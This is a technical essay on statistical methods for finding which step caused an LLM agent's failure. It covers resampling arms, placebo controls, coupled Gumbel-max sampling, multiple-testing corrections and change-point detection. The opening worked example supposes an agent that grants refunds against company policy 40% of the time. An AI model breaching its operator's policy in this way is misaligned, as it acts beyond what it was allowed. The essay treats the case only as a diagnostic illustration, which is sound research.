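Consider an agent that handles a complaint in three steps. It looks up the order, decides whether to issue a refund, and writes a message to the customer. A refund would break company policy, but the agent grants one 40% of the time, however it carried out the lookup. The message has no influence on whether the run fails. In the recorded run the agent granted the refund, so the run counts as a failure. The researcher resamples each step in turn and runs many rollouts:

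| Step | Failure rate, step resampled | Failure rate, step kept | Recorded outcome minus resampled rate | Kept rate minus resampled rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup | 40% | 40% | 60 points | 0 points |
| Decision | 40% | 100% | 60 points | 60 points |
| Message | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0 points |

Resampling the lookup helps only because the agent then makes the decision again, and gets it right 60% of the time. Compared with the recorded outcome, the lookup therefore seems to matter exactly as much as the decision, and more rollouts would only make the researcher more confident in that wrong answer. A fresh original arm keeps the lookup and resamples everything after it. The agent then makes the decision again in both arms, so the difference between them is zero.

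The recorded outcome is a single rollout from the original arm, and here the researcher chose it because it failed. If researchers choose runs without looking at the outcome, comparing the recorded outcome with the replacement arm is correct on average but very noisy. The standard error can't fall below that of one rollout, however large the replacement arm is, and at a success rate of 0.5 that is 50 percentage points. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* uses recorded outcomes in this way to train agents, where the noise can average out over many runs, but that doesn't help someone who wants to understand one run.

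A fresh original arm often needs no extra rollouts, because neighbouring steps can share them, as in *Thought Anchors*. A researcher who has resampled every step only needs to subtract each failure rate from the next one. In the example, the differences are 0, 60 and 0 points, which add up to the gap between the 40% failure rate at the start and the recorded failure, which counts as 100%.

### The latest-step rule in Causal Agent Replay

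Shah handles the problem differently in *Causal Agent Replay*, an open-source tool for finding the step that caused an agent's failure. For each step, the tool keeps all earlier steps as recorded, samples a new action from the same model, and runs the agent to the end many times. Since the model and its settings don't change, the agent could have taken the new actions in the original run. The tool reports a Wilson interval for the failure rate and a bootstrap interval for its shift from the recorded run.

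Shah recognises that an irrelevant early step can show a large shift, so the tool identifies the cause as the latest step whose interval excludes zero, whatever the size of its shift. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, the last point at which a new decision can still rescue the run. In the refund example, the shifts are 60, 60 and 0 points, so the rule correctly picks the second step, the decision.

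Shah tested the rule on a synthetic three-step system in which the middle step determined the outcome. The rule identified that step, and resampling after that step had no significant effect. The test confirms that the rule works when one step determines the outcome, which is the situation it was designed for.

Failures that develop gradually are harder to attribute to one step. Suppose a run has four steps, and resampling from each of them leads to failure 20%, 60%, 95% and 100% of the time. The differences between neighbouring rates show that the first step raised the failure rate by 40 points, the second by 35 and the third by 5. With 100 rollouts per step, four successes are enough for the bootstrap interval for the success rate to exclude zero, so the rule will usually pick the third step. With ten rollouts per step, four successes are still needed. Resampling from the third step will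 almost never produce that many, so the rule will most often pick the second. The chosen step therefore depends on the number of rollouts, and it is usually not the first step, which has the largest effect.

The rule is still useful for deciding where to put a safeguard, because it estimates how long the failure remained avoidable. It is less suited to finding the step that made the failure likely, and a false alarm at any later step would also cause the wrong step to be selected. For failures that require a combination of two mistakes, Shah offers a separate method based on Shapley values.

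### The placebo arm in ReplayRCA

In *ReplayRCA*'s simulated shop, Canale and Soulis compare runs that use a replacement action with placebo runs, which replay the agent's own action through the same restart procedure. The difference between them therefore excludes both the agent's chance of recovering on its own and any effect of the restart itself.

In the benchmark's post-hoc track, 13 frontier models act as diagnosers. Each reads the full record of a failed run, is told that the run failed but not why, and names one step and one replacement action. Canale and Soulis delete or shorten the free text in these actions so that a diagnoser can't pass instructions to the agent. Comparison with the placebo wouldn't remove the effect of such instructions, because only the replacement arm would contain them.

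To select failures that were likely to recur, Canale and Soulis kept a failed run only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. They then restarted each remaining run at its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and kept it if at most one of five rollouts succeeded. Of 78 repeatable failures, 62 passed this second test. These runs have 66 steps on average.

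Even these failures often disappeared by chance. As a placebo, Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and replayed the agent's own action, which changes nothing. The agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, a diagnoser that contributed nothing would appear to repair more than a quarter of the failures. After subtracting the placebo's success rate, the effect was −0.6 points.

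The success rate was probably so high because a random step often comes before the agent's mistake, so the agent gets another chance to avoid it. The diagnosers mostly chose steps where recovery was rarer, and the placebo succeeded only about 6% of the time at the steps they chose. It succeeded 19% of the time when the chosen step was in the first quarter of the run. It never succeeded at the final step, because replaying the last action reproduces the recorded result.

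The corrected value of −0.6 has a 95% interval of −2 to 0 points. The interval should extend at least 4 points on either side if each of the 62 runs had two independent sets of five rollouts, given the 27.7% success rate and only three runs in which all five rollouts succeeded. The two arms may have shared rollouts, since they are the same intervention here and Canale and Soulis's software stores every continuation. If they did, the result confirms that the subtraction works but doesn't show how much noise remains after it.

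The placebo also has to start from the same step as the replacement. The agent succeeded 48.7% of the time with GPT-6 Luna as diagnoser and 45.5% with Claude Opus 5.5. Subtracting each diagnoser's placebo success rate left Luna with 37.1 points and Opus with 42.9, because the agent recovered by itself more often from the steps Luna had chosen. These differences are within the noise, but they show how a placebo can reverse a ranking. Subtracting one overall recovery rate from both scores would have left Luna ahead.

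### What five rollouts per arm can show

In one failed run that Canale and Soulis describe, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the automatic check found the email to the customer missing or incomplete. Seven diagnosers replaced the email at step 43 of 44, and each time all five rollouts succeeded. In the placebo arm, where the original email was sent again, one of five rollouts succeeded.

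The estimated effect is 80 points, but Newcombe's 95% interval runs from 19 to 96. The two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 0.048. If six of the ten rollouts succeed and the arms don't differ, all five rollouts in one particular arm succeed with probability 5/210, and doubling this to cover both arms gives the p-value. The p-value is barely below the usual 5% threshold even before correcting for the hundreds of other diagnoses in the benchmark, so one such comparison is weak evidence.

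Combining the diagnosers' results makes the evidence much stronger. Nine diagnosers replaced the email at step 43, and 43 of their 45 rollouts succeeded. If the replacement emails were similar enough to count as one treatment, the p-value against the placebo's one success in five is about 0.0003. The automatic check also flagged the email, which supports the same conclusion. The size of the effect remains uncertain because all nine comparisons use the same five placebo rollouts, and the placebo's true success rate could be anywhere from 4% to 62%. Extra rollouts would be most useful in the placebo arm.

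Another diagnoser changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of the five rollouts with the new amount succeeded, compared with three of five in the placebo arm. The apparent harm of 60 percentage points has a p-value of 0.17, so it could easily be chance. The placebo arm also tests the effect of resampling the email at step 43, because it keeps step 42 and lets the agent write a new email. The agent succeeded in three of five rollouts with a new email and one of five with the original. This difference of 40 percentage points is in the expected direction, but five rollouts per arm are far too few to confirm it.

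The diagnosers' answers also vary. Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose all 62 runs twice. Its average score was 37.1 points the first time and 33.5 the second, a change of −3.5 points before rounding, with an interval from −13 to 6. For a single run, the two scores differed by 21 points on average. Some of this difference comes from the rollouts, since two sets of five rollouts with a true success rate of 50% differ by 25 points on average. Changes in the diagnosis probably contributed too, because chance differences are smaller when the success rate is near 0% or 100%, as it was for many runs, and Luna named the same step only 74% of the time.

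### Shared random numbers

A fresh original arm or placebo removes the bias from chance recovery, but it adds sampling error of its own. Shared random numbers can reduce the sampling error of the comparison. The researcher pairs each rollout in one arm with a rollout in the other and uses the same random draws for both, so that good or bad luck tends to affect both outcomes. If X and Y are the outcomes of a pair, the variance of the difference is

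Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

When the two arms share random draws, the variance of the estimated difference between them falls by twice their covariance, which is zero for independent draws. If both arms have the same variance and their outcomes have correlation ρ, sharing draws multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, half as many rollouts give the same precision. A negative correlation would make the estimate noisier than it would be with independent draws.

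The benefit is largest when a step has a small effect. Suppose a step raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, and sharing works so well that the step changes failure to success in 10% of pairs and never does the reverse. The other 90% of pairs have equal outcomes, so they add no noise when estimating the direction of the effect. An exact test on the pairs that differ needs about 80 pairs in total for 80% power, while independent draws need roughly 400 rollouts per arm. In practice, the step will also change success to failure in some pairs, so the saving will be smaller.

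Paired tests such as those in *evalci* suit this design because each rollout in one arm corresponds to a specific rollout in the other. A permutation baseline should likewise swap outcomes within pairs instead of shuffling them all together.

Shah mentions shared random numbers as a way to isolate a step's direct effect, but on average they estimate the same total effect as independent draws, because each rollout on its own still has its usual distribution. With perfect sharing, however, resampling an irrelevant step, such as the lookup in the refund example, would not change the decision, so the difference would be zero in every pair, not just on average.

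### Gumbel-max sampling

To share randomness between two rollouts, a researcher needs a sampler that separates the model's probabilities from the random draws. Gumbel-max sampling does this in three steps. For each possible token v, the sampler draws a number u_v between 0 and 1 and converts it to noise from a Gumbel distribution, g_v = −ln(−ln u_v). It adds this noise to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total:

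token = argmax over v of [ ln p_v + g_v ]

With fresh noise at each position, the sampler picks each token with exactly its assigned probability. The researcher can then reuse the same noise in the other arm, where the probabilities differ because the preceding text differs.

Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the noise is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. Adding the noise to each token's natural log probability gives −0.21 for A and −0.42 for B, so the sampler picks A. If the other arm's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the same noise gives −0.06 and −0.70, and the sampler picks A again. If they are 0.45 and 0.55, the totals are −0.50 and −0.10, and it picks B. When one arm has the original probabilities and the other has this last pair, they pick the same token 85% of the time with shared noise, compared with 49% with independent draws.

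*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes the general property, called counterfactual stability, that the sampler switches from one token to another only if the second token's probability has grown relative to the first's. Top-p and top-k sampling can break this property, but shared noise still made the texts more similar in the paper's experiments.

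Using the same random seed in both arms is usually not enough to separate a step's effect from chance. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated epidemic. A vaccine with no effect should leave the simulation unchanged. But if the program draws one more random number for each vaccinated person, every later event gets a different number. In a language model, a replacement sentence that is one token longer causes the same shift.

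Buffalo and colleagues solve this by computing each random number from a label for the event that uses it, such as "person 12 meets person 30 on day 5". *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for language-model agents. It labels the noise by the agent's turn, the line within the turn, and the position within the line, so two rollouts can return to using the same noise after a difference in length. The replacement step gets new noise, and the steps after it reuse the original noise.

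A placebo arm, which replays the original step with the same noise, can test whether the noise sharing works. Its rollout should match the original exactly. Any difference comes from misaligned draws, tools that behave differently, or nondeterministic serving.

### Measured savings

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) measures how much shared noise reduces the number of samples needed to compare two models on the same questions with a given error. For Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the reduction was 40% on a set of multiple-choice computer science questions. It reached 75% for sufficiently similar models, but there was essentially no reduction for very different ones.

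These savings may not carry over to influence estimates. The two arms of an influence study use the same model, which should make them more alike than two different models. But a rollout can continue for thousands of tokens after the step, which gives the texts room to diverge, whereas the multiple-choice answers were only a single letter.

Surio and colleagues' evidence comes closer to an influence study. They trained small Qwen models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and estimated the effect of single decisions, such as a search query, by replacing them. In a test on 1,036 decisions, when the two arms shared noise, their outcomes had an average correlation of 0.57. That reduces the variance to 43% of what independent rollouts would give, which is equivalent to running 2.3 times as many of them. With one seed for the whole run, the correlation was only 0.29.

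Surio and colleagues also checked how often a single pair pointed in the wrong direction, using estimates from 128 rollouts as the reference. For decisions with effects of at least 5 points, this happened 6.9% of the time with shared noise and 21.7% with independent draws. Much of the improvement comes from pairs with equal outcomes, which made up 71% of the training pairs with shared noise and 48% without it. Among pairs whose outcomes differed, about 24% were wrong with shared noise and 42% without it, so a single pair is still unreliable even with good sharing. The reference estimates also have standard errors of about 4 points or more at rates near 0.5, so some of the smallest effects may have had the wrong sign in the reference.

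Researchers who can't control a model's sampler may still be able to share the randomness of its environment between rollouts. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, gives an agent's rollouts the same tool faults and grading errors while the model samples independently. The variance of the difference between two rollouts then falls by the share that comes from the environment. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026), which studies game-playing agents without a language model, sharing the game's random events reduced the average spread between alternative continuations from 0.455 to 0.142. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) deletes one agent's actions from a simulated firefighting effort. In at least 120 of the 180 cases where this changed the combined effort, the estimated effect did not vary between draws when the runs with and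 without those actions shared the fire's randomness.

Each pair should get its own random draws. If a study used one schedule of tool faults for every pair, its result would apply only to that schedule. Sakib points out that sharing a schedule among many rollouts makes comparisons between them more precise but makes their average success rate a less reliable estimate of the agent's overall rate.

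### When the texts diverge

Shared noise only helps while the two arms remain similar. Chatzi and colleagues had a Llama model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The new story matched the original through the search for a legendary island, but ended in a reunion with a lost lover instead of tragedy. A seemingly irrelevant change can slightly shift the probabilities at every token, and one different token changes the context for all later tokens.

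Surio and colleagues derive a lower bound on how long two texts stay identical. Suppose that, as long as the texts agree, their next-token distributions differ by a total variation distance of at most ε. The probability that L tokens all match is then at least

((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))^L

For a difference of 0.001 per token, the bound is 82% after 100 tokens and 2% after 2,000, about the length of a rollout from the middle of a *Thought Anchors* trace. Real texts may agree for longer, and texts that differ can still reach the same answer, but the bound gives little reason to expect large savings on long reasoning traces. Neither Surio and colleagues nor Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured the effects of single sentences in such traces.

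The correlation also depends on the size of the effect. Surio and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.72 for effects below 5 points and 0.21 for those above 40. The higher correlation for small effects is useful because they require the most rollouts. Higher temperatures, longer continuations and unpredictable tools reduce the correlation. When Surio and colleagues replaced 30% of the retrieved passages at random, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.36. A pilot with a few dozen pairs can show whether sharing is worthwhile for a particular system.

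### What depends on the choice of sampler

Many samplers produce the same token probabilities but pair the outcomes of the two arms differently. Suppose the success rate is 60% in both arms, and each outcome depends on one random number between 0 and 1. If both arms succeed when the number is below 0.6, the outcomes always match. If the original arm succeeds below 0.6 and the replacement arm succeeds above 0.4, the success rates are still 60%, but the outcomes differ in 80% of pairs. The average effect is zero under both pairings, but none of the failed original runs would have succeeded with the replacement step under the first pairing, while all of them would have under the second.

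In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2026) objects to Gumbel-max counterfactuals for this reason. In one example, a model chooses among three options with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and picks the second. A different prompt would have given probabilities of 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Given the original choice, Gumbel-max sampling changes the first and third probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers argues that nothing in the original choice justifies this change, which comes only from the sampler.

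Beckers proposes treating the model as truly random. One can then run it again with a different prompt to see what it might have written. This works with any model, including those available only through a provider. Beckers also argues against favouring outputs close to the original when the goal is to explain an output, because this makes it harder to find changes that would have led to a different result.

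No one seems to have replied directly to Beckers, but earlier work addresses part of the objection. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that two samplers can agree on the effect of every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. They defend Gumbel noise because it is simple and has a long history in models of human choice. These reasons of convenience don't show that the resulting counterfactuals are true of the model. Chatzi and colleagues also accept that counterfactual stability may not suit every application. Beckers doesn't regard the two approaches as rivals, and shows how to add a preference for similar outputs to the simpler one when a task calls for it.

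The objection applies to claims about individual runs, such as "this failure would have happened even without the sentence", but not to average effects estimated with shared noise. Each arm's expected success rate is the same under any valid sampler, so the choice of sampler changes only the variance of the estimated difference between arms. To support a claim about an individual run, a researcher also needs to justify the particular sampler used.

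Measures that compare rollouts pair by pair also depend on the sampler. Suppose 60% of rollouts in one arm and 50% in the other are good, and a judge picks the better of each pair or declares a tie. With independent draws, the first arm wins 30% of pairs and loses 20%. With shared noise and a single choice between a good and a bad answer, it wins 10% and loses none. Wins exceed losses by 10 percentage points in both cases, but the win rate is three times as high with independent draws. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that the choice of sampler can change rankings. When a judge compared six Llama models in pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first with independent draws, but the uncompressed model ranked first alone with shared noise.

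## Testing many steps at once

A 5% significance level limits false alarms for one test, but a study that measures every sentence in a trace runs the test many times. The traces in *Thought Anchors* average 144 sentences. If no sentence in a trace of that length had any effect, about seven would still pass a 5% test (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). The chance that none would pass is less than 0.1%.

The false alarms can also look large. With 100 rollouts per arm and success rates near 0.5, a sentence with no effect shows a shift of 20 points or more only 0.5% of the time. But about half of all traces with 144 such sentences will contain at least one shift that large. The largest apparent effect in a trace where no sentence has an effect is therefore typically about 20 points, which would stand out in a plot.

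### Selection inflates the top-ranked effect

Ranking steps by their estimates favours those that sampling error happened to inflate, so the top-ranked effect is usually overstated. A significance threshold has the same effect. With 100 rollouts per arm, an estimate has to reach about 14 points to pass a 5% test. A step with a true effect of 10 points can pass only if the study overestimates it, and the estimates that pass average about 18 points. Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but makes this overestimation worse. After a correction for 144 tests, the same step's estimate has to reach 25 points, and the estimates that pass average about 28.

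Fresh rollouts solve this problem and are the basis of staged screening. The researcher uses the first set of rollouts only to choose steps, then runs new rollouts in both arms for those steps and reports the effect from the new set alone. The new estimate is unbiased because its sampling error played no part in the choice. Averaging two sets of equal size would bring back half of the bias. The second test also needs a milder correction, because it only has to account for the number of shortlisted steps.

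If the researcher cannot run more rollouts, they can shrink the estimates toward zero instead. Suppose the true effects of the steps vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, and each estimate has a standard error of s. The best guess for a true effect is the estimate multiplied by τ²/(τ² + s²). If τ is 5 points and s is 7.1, an estimate of 20 points suggests a true effect of about 7. The formula assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. If most steps have no effect and a few have large ones, it shrinks the large ones too much.

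### Two error rates and three corrections

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the steps that a study flags, counted as zero if it flags none. Limiting the family-wise error rate is appropriate when a single false claim would do harm. Limiting the false discovery rate is more lenient and suits a search for steps to investigate further.

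Bonferroni's correction limits the family-wise error rate by dividing the significance level, here 0.05, by the number of tests, m. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee but compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, then flags the steps with the k smallest p-values.

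For eight tests, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.00625 throughout. The other two vary:

| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Flagged by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0010 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | All three |
| 0.0065 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.0270 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.0300 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
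| 0.0450 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | None |
| 0.3500 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | None |
| 0.7000 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | None |

Without correction, the test would flag six of the eight steps. The fourth-smallest p-value is above its own Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, but the procedure still flags that step because the fifth-smallest is below its threshold. Holm's correction is better for testing because it flags every step that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, but Bonferroni's fixed threshold is easier to use for planning.

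The number m has to include every test the researcher ran. Chandrahas compares the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and applies Holm's correction to all 36 pairs of models. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are no longer significant. Correcting for only those eight gaps would have been too lenient, because the ranking depends on all 36 comparisons. Similarly, if a researcher tests 144 sentences and writes about the top five, m is 144.

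### What a correction costs in rollouts

A Bonferroni correction for 144 tests lowers the significance level to 0.05/144, or 0.00035. This raises z₁ in the sample-size formula from 1.96 to 3.58 and (z₁ + z₂)² from 7.85 to 19.5, so the study needs about 2.5 times as many rollouts. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% with 80% power takes about 225 rollouts per arm instead of 91. With 100 rollouts per arm, the smallest effect the study can reliably detect increases from 19 to 29 points.

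Further tests add relatively little. Ten times as many would raise the requirement only from 225 to about 285 rollouts per arm.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs fewer rollouts if many steps have real effects. When it flags ten of 144 steps, the tenth only has to reach a p-value of 0.0035, which takes about 163 rollouts per arm for the same 20-point shift. But real effects seem to be rare. If about 2% of steps matter, as Du and colleagues found for one small model, a 144-step trace contains about three of them, and the procedure needs about 195 rollouts per arm.

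### The smallest p-value that a test can give

With very few rollouts, no result can pass a corrected threshold. The most extreme result is a complete reversal, where every rollout succeeds in one arm and none in the other. For this result, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n rollouts out of 2n, which is 0.008 for five rollouts per arm, 0.0006 for seven and 0.00016 for eight. With seven or fewer rollouts per arm, no step in a 144-step trace can pass Bonferroni's correction, whatever its true effect. With eight, only a complete reversal can pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure hardly helps, because with five rollouts per arm it would need at least 23 complete reversals in the same trace to flag any of them.

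The number of shuffles also limits permutation tests, because the smallest possible p-value with B random shuffles is 1/(B + 1). A thousand shuffles are enough for one step but not for Bonferroni's correction over 144 steps, which requires at least 2,879 and preferably many more. Chandrahas's results may show this limit, since five of the eight neighbouring gaps have the same corrected p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 times the smallest value that 10,000 shuffles can give.

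### Neighbouring steps share an arm

The corrections must also account for dependence between the tests. Let q₁₂ be the success rate of the rollouts that start just after step 12. The estimated effect of step 12 is q₁₂ − q₁₁, and that of step 13 is q₁₃ − q₁₂, so the batch of rollouts behind q₁₂ counts positively in the first estimate and negatively in the second. If each rate has variance v, each difference has variance 2v and neighbouring differences have covariance −v, so their correlation is −0.5. Estimates for steps further apart share no batch, so their sampling errors are uncorrelated.

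A chance dip in the batch shared by two neighbouring steps looks like a mistake that the second step corrects. The correlation doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them more likely to come in pairs. If one step is a false alarm in a 5% test, the chance that the next one is too rises from 5% to about 18%. When two neighbouring steps have large effects in opposite directions, rerunning the batch between them checks both estimates with little extra compute.

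A semantic filter weakens the correlation because the replacement arm uses only part of the shared batch. The correlation is −0.33 if 50 of 100 rollouts are valid replacements at each step, and −0.17 if 20 are.

Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections remain valid under any dependence between tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has a weaker guarantee, which covers independent tests and a particular form of positive dependence (*False discovery rate control with compound p-values*, 2025). Without any assumption about dependence, the false discovery rate can exceed the chosen level by a factor of up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m for m tests, which is about 5.6 for 144 tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction divides every threshold by this factor to restore the guarantee. With 144 tests, this makes the thresholds for the five smallest p-values stricter than Bonferroni's, so Holm's correction is usually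 better when a trace contains only a few real effects.

The actual inflation is probably small. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) disproved the conjecture that the procedure keeps the false discovery rate within the chosen level for two-sided tests of correlated, normally distributed estimates. At a chosen level of 5%, Lei's constructed examples reach about 6.3%, although the true worst case may be higher. Those examples rely on a single random factor that influences many tests at once, whereas each estimate in a trace is correlated only with its two neighbours. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) cites extensive work showing that, with many weakly dependent tests, the share of false discoveries behaves much as it does under independence. The ordinary procedure is therefore reasonable for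 finding candidates, while Holm's is safer for a claim about a particular step.

### The latest-step rule

Shah's rule, which selects the latest step whose 95% interval excludes zero, doesn't correct for the number of steps. If 20 steps with no effect follow the true cause and their tests are independent, the chance of selecting one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. More rollouts narrow the intervals but don't reduce this error, since each interval still misses the true value 5% of the time. Counting only effects in the direction of harm lowers the chance to about 40%.

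These figures apply when the researcher compares each step with a fresh original arm. Shah instead compares each step with the recorded outcome. If the run is certain to fail after the true cause, every rollout from a later step also fails, and no false alarm can occur. This holds only if the outcome measure is perfect. If a judge model mistakes 5% of failures for successes, 100 rollouts from a late step will contain at least four apparent successes 74% of the time, which is enough for the interval to exclude zero. The rule will then almost always select one of the last steps. A fresh original arm removes this bias because the judge makes the same errors in both arms.

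Reducing the remaining false alarms requires a correction for multiple tests. For a run of 30 steps, Bonferroni's correction uses 99.8% intervals, which require about twice as many rollouts for the same power.

Retesting usually takes less compute because only the flagged steps need new rollouts. The researcher reruns both arms for the latest flagged step and accepts it if the new interval also excludes zero. Otherwise, the researcher retests the previous flagged step, and so on. A step with no effect passes both tests with probability 0.05², or 0.0025, so with 20 such steps the chance of a wrong answer is about 5%. The true cause also has to pass twice, so both rounds need enough rollouts to detect it.

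### Modelling the whole curve

Change-point detection uses the whole trace instead of testing each step separately. It assumes that the success rate stays constant over stretches of steps and jumps suddenly between them. All batches within a stretch estimate the same rate, so the method can pool them.

Du and colleagues used an algorithm called PELT to divide each trace into stretches. For a stretch with K successes in N rollouts and p̂ = K/N, the cost is

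−[ K ln p̂ + (N − K) ln(1 − p̂) ]

The algorithm finds the division with the lowest total misfit plus a fixed penalty for each jump. Suppose the success rate is 50% at ten positions and 70% at the next ten, with 50 rollouts at each position. Placing a jump in the middle reduces the misfit by 21, which is more than the penalty of 6 that Du and colleagues used for most of their data. With only one position on each side, the jump would reduce the misfit by 2.1, so the algorithm would leave it out.

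The penalty replaces a correction for multiple tests. Du and colleagues chose it by simulating traces with no effects and requiring that the algorithm find a jump in at most 2% of them, which led to higher penalties for the longest traces. They then kept only jumps that had at least a 95% probability of exceeding 10 points and that they could locate at a single step. Of 17,310 jumps, 7,563 met both conditions.

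They compared the full procedure with separate tests for each step, using simulated traces with 50 rollouts at every position. All the methods looked for shifts of more than 10 points:

| Method | Traces without effects in which it flags a step | Detects a 15-point jump | Detects a 20-point jump | Detects a 30-point jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate tests, uncorrected | 14–25% | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% |
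| Separate tests, Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.2% or less | 1.3% or less | 4.8% or less | 33% or less |
| Change-point detection | 0.01–0.04% | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% |

The simulation favours change-point detection because the simulated traces have exactly the flat stretches that the method assumes. But the method also did well on real traces, where 97% to 99% of the steps it selected passed again in Du and colleagues' split-half retest, compared with 10% to 36% for separate tests.

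However, a retest on the same trace can't show whether the model of the curve is right. In simulated traces where the success rate climbs gradually over five steps, the procedure credits a single step 81% of the time, and it would probably make the same mistake with new rollouts. Du and colleagues found signs of gradual climbs in 2% to 13% of real traces, most often in the language model's reasoning mode. The procedure also misses an effect that lasts for only one position, such as a mistake that the next step corrects, because each stretch must contain at least two positions. Du and colleagues report that such spikes are rare.

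Change-point detection doesn't combine easily with a semantic filter. The filter keeps a different subset of rollouts for each step, so there is no longer a single curve to divide into segments.

### Forking Paths and later uses

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced change-point detection to this kind of analysis to find forking tokens, where choosing a different token leads to a very different outcome. They started with an answer that GPT-3.5 had written with greedy decoding. At each token, they considered up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then weighted the final answers by the model's own probabilities to get an outcome distribution for every position. This took about a million tokens per answer.

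To find sudden changes, they measured how far each distribution was from the first and fitted a Bayesian model with straight-line segments to the resulting curve. They counted an answer as having a change point if the Bayes factor was above 9, which here meant that at least one change was more than nine times as probable as none.

By this standard, 63% of answers contained a change point when the task was to join the last letters of four names. The share was 43% on MMLU, 27% to 32% on two sets of maths problems and one of multi-step trivia questions, 7% for short stories and 0% for a simple coin-flip puzzle. These shares are rough because each task had only about 30 questions, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure is 45% to 78%. In one trivia question about an actress, the correct answer was the most likely outcome until GPT-3.5 named the wrong person in its first reasoning step. After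 that, nearly all continuations gave the wrong answer.

The Bayes factor applies to the whole answer, so long answers don't automatically produce more false alarms, the way separate tests for each token would. But a threshold of 9 doesn't guarantee a particular error rate. The software rescaled each curve before fitting it and often found change points in curves that were almost flat. Bigelow and colleagues reduced this problem by hand-tuning a noise setting and adding a little random noise to the curves. Calibrating the threshold on simulated traces without effects, as Du and colleagues did, is more reliable.

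*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, combines PELT with smoothing inside each stretch. With a small Llama model, 30 samples per alternative and measurements at every fourth token, smoothing improved the estimates as much as taking 3.3 times as many samples. With 100 samples, it gave no improvement. At the largest jumps, of 20 points or more, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw data. The method's 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time, so the paper recommends using only the point estimates.

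Other work uses simpler rules. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) looks for forking tokens with small batches of rollouts, which avoids flagging places where a model's probability is merely split between synonyms. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) places the fork in a reasoning trace where the probability of one answer jumps towards 1 and stays there. Requiring the change to last gives some protection against a single noisy batch. A rule that picked the largest jump would find a fork in every trace, even one where no step mattered.

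### Influence between pairs of sentences or agents

The number of tests grows much faster when researchers test every pair of sentences for influence. A trace of 144 sentences has 144 × 143/2 = 10,296 pairs of an earlier and a later sentence, and about 515 of them would pass a 5% test by chance. With a Bonferroni correction over all pairs, detecting a 20-point shift takes about 337 rollouts per arm, only 1.5 times as many as with 144 tests. Researchers can use the same two arms to measure a sentence's effect on every later sentence.

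Bogdan and colleagues' trace about page numbers has at least 90 sentences, which make at least 4,005 pairs. With 100 rollouts per arm, an effect on a later sentence that appears in about half of the rollouts must exceed about 31 percentage points to pass a Bonferroni correction. Only four of the 20 effects they describe are that large. The threshold is lower for rarer sentences, but the semantic filter raises it again.

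Among the smaller effects, the sentence that states the final difference, "So, the difference is 187 - 98 = 89", raised the probability of each of six later checks by 16 to 28 points. All six estimates use the same rollouts, so they are not independent evidence. If the original arm happened to contain more rollouts in which the model double-checks its work, all six estimates would be higher.

A permutation test can correct for testing many later sentences at once. The researcher shuffles whole rollouts between the two arms of the comparison for one sentence, recomputes that sentence's effect on every later sentence, and records the largest effect. Repeating this many times shows how large the largest effect tends to be by chance. Shuffling whole rollouts preserves the correlations between later sentences. An observed effect that exceeds 95% of these maxima is significant at the 5% level,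 corrected for the number of later sentences. A study of the whole trace then has to correct only for the number of earlier sentences, rather than for the number of sentence pairs.

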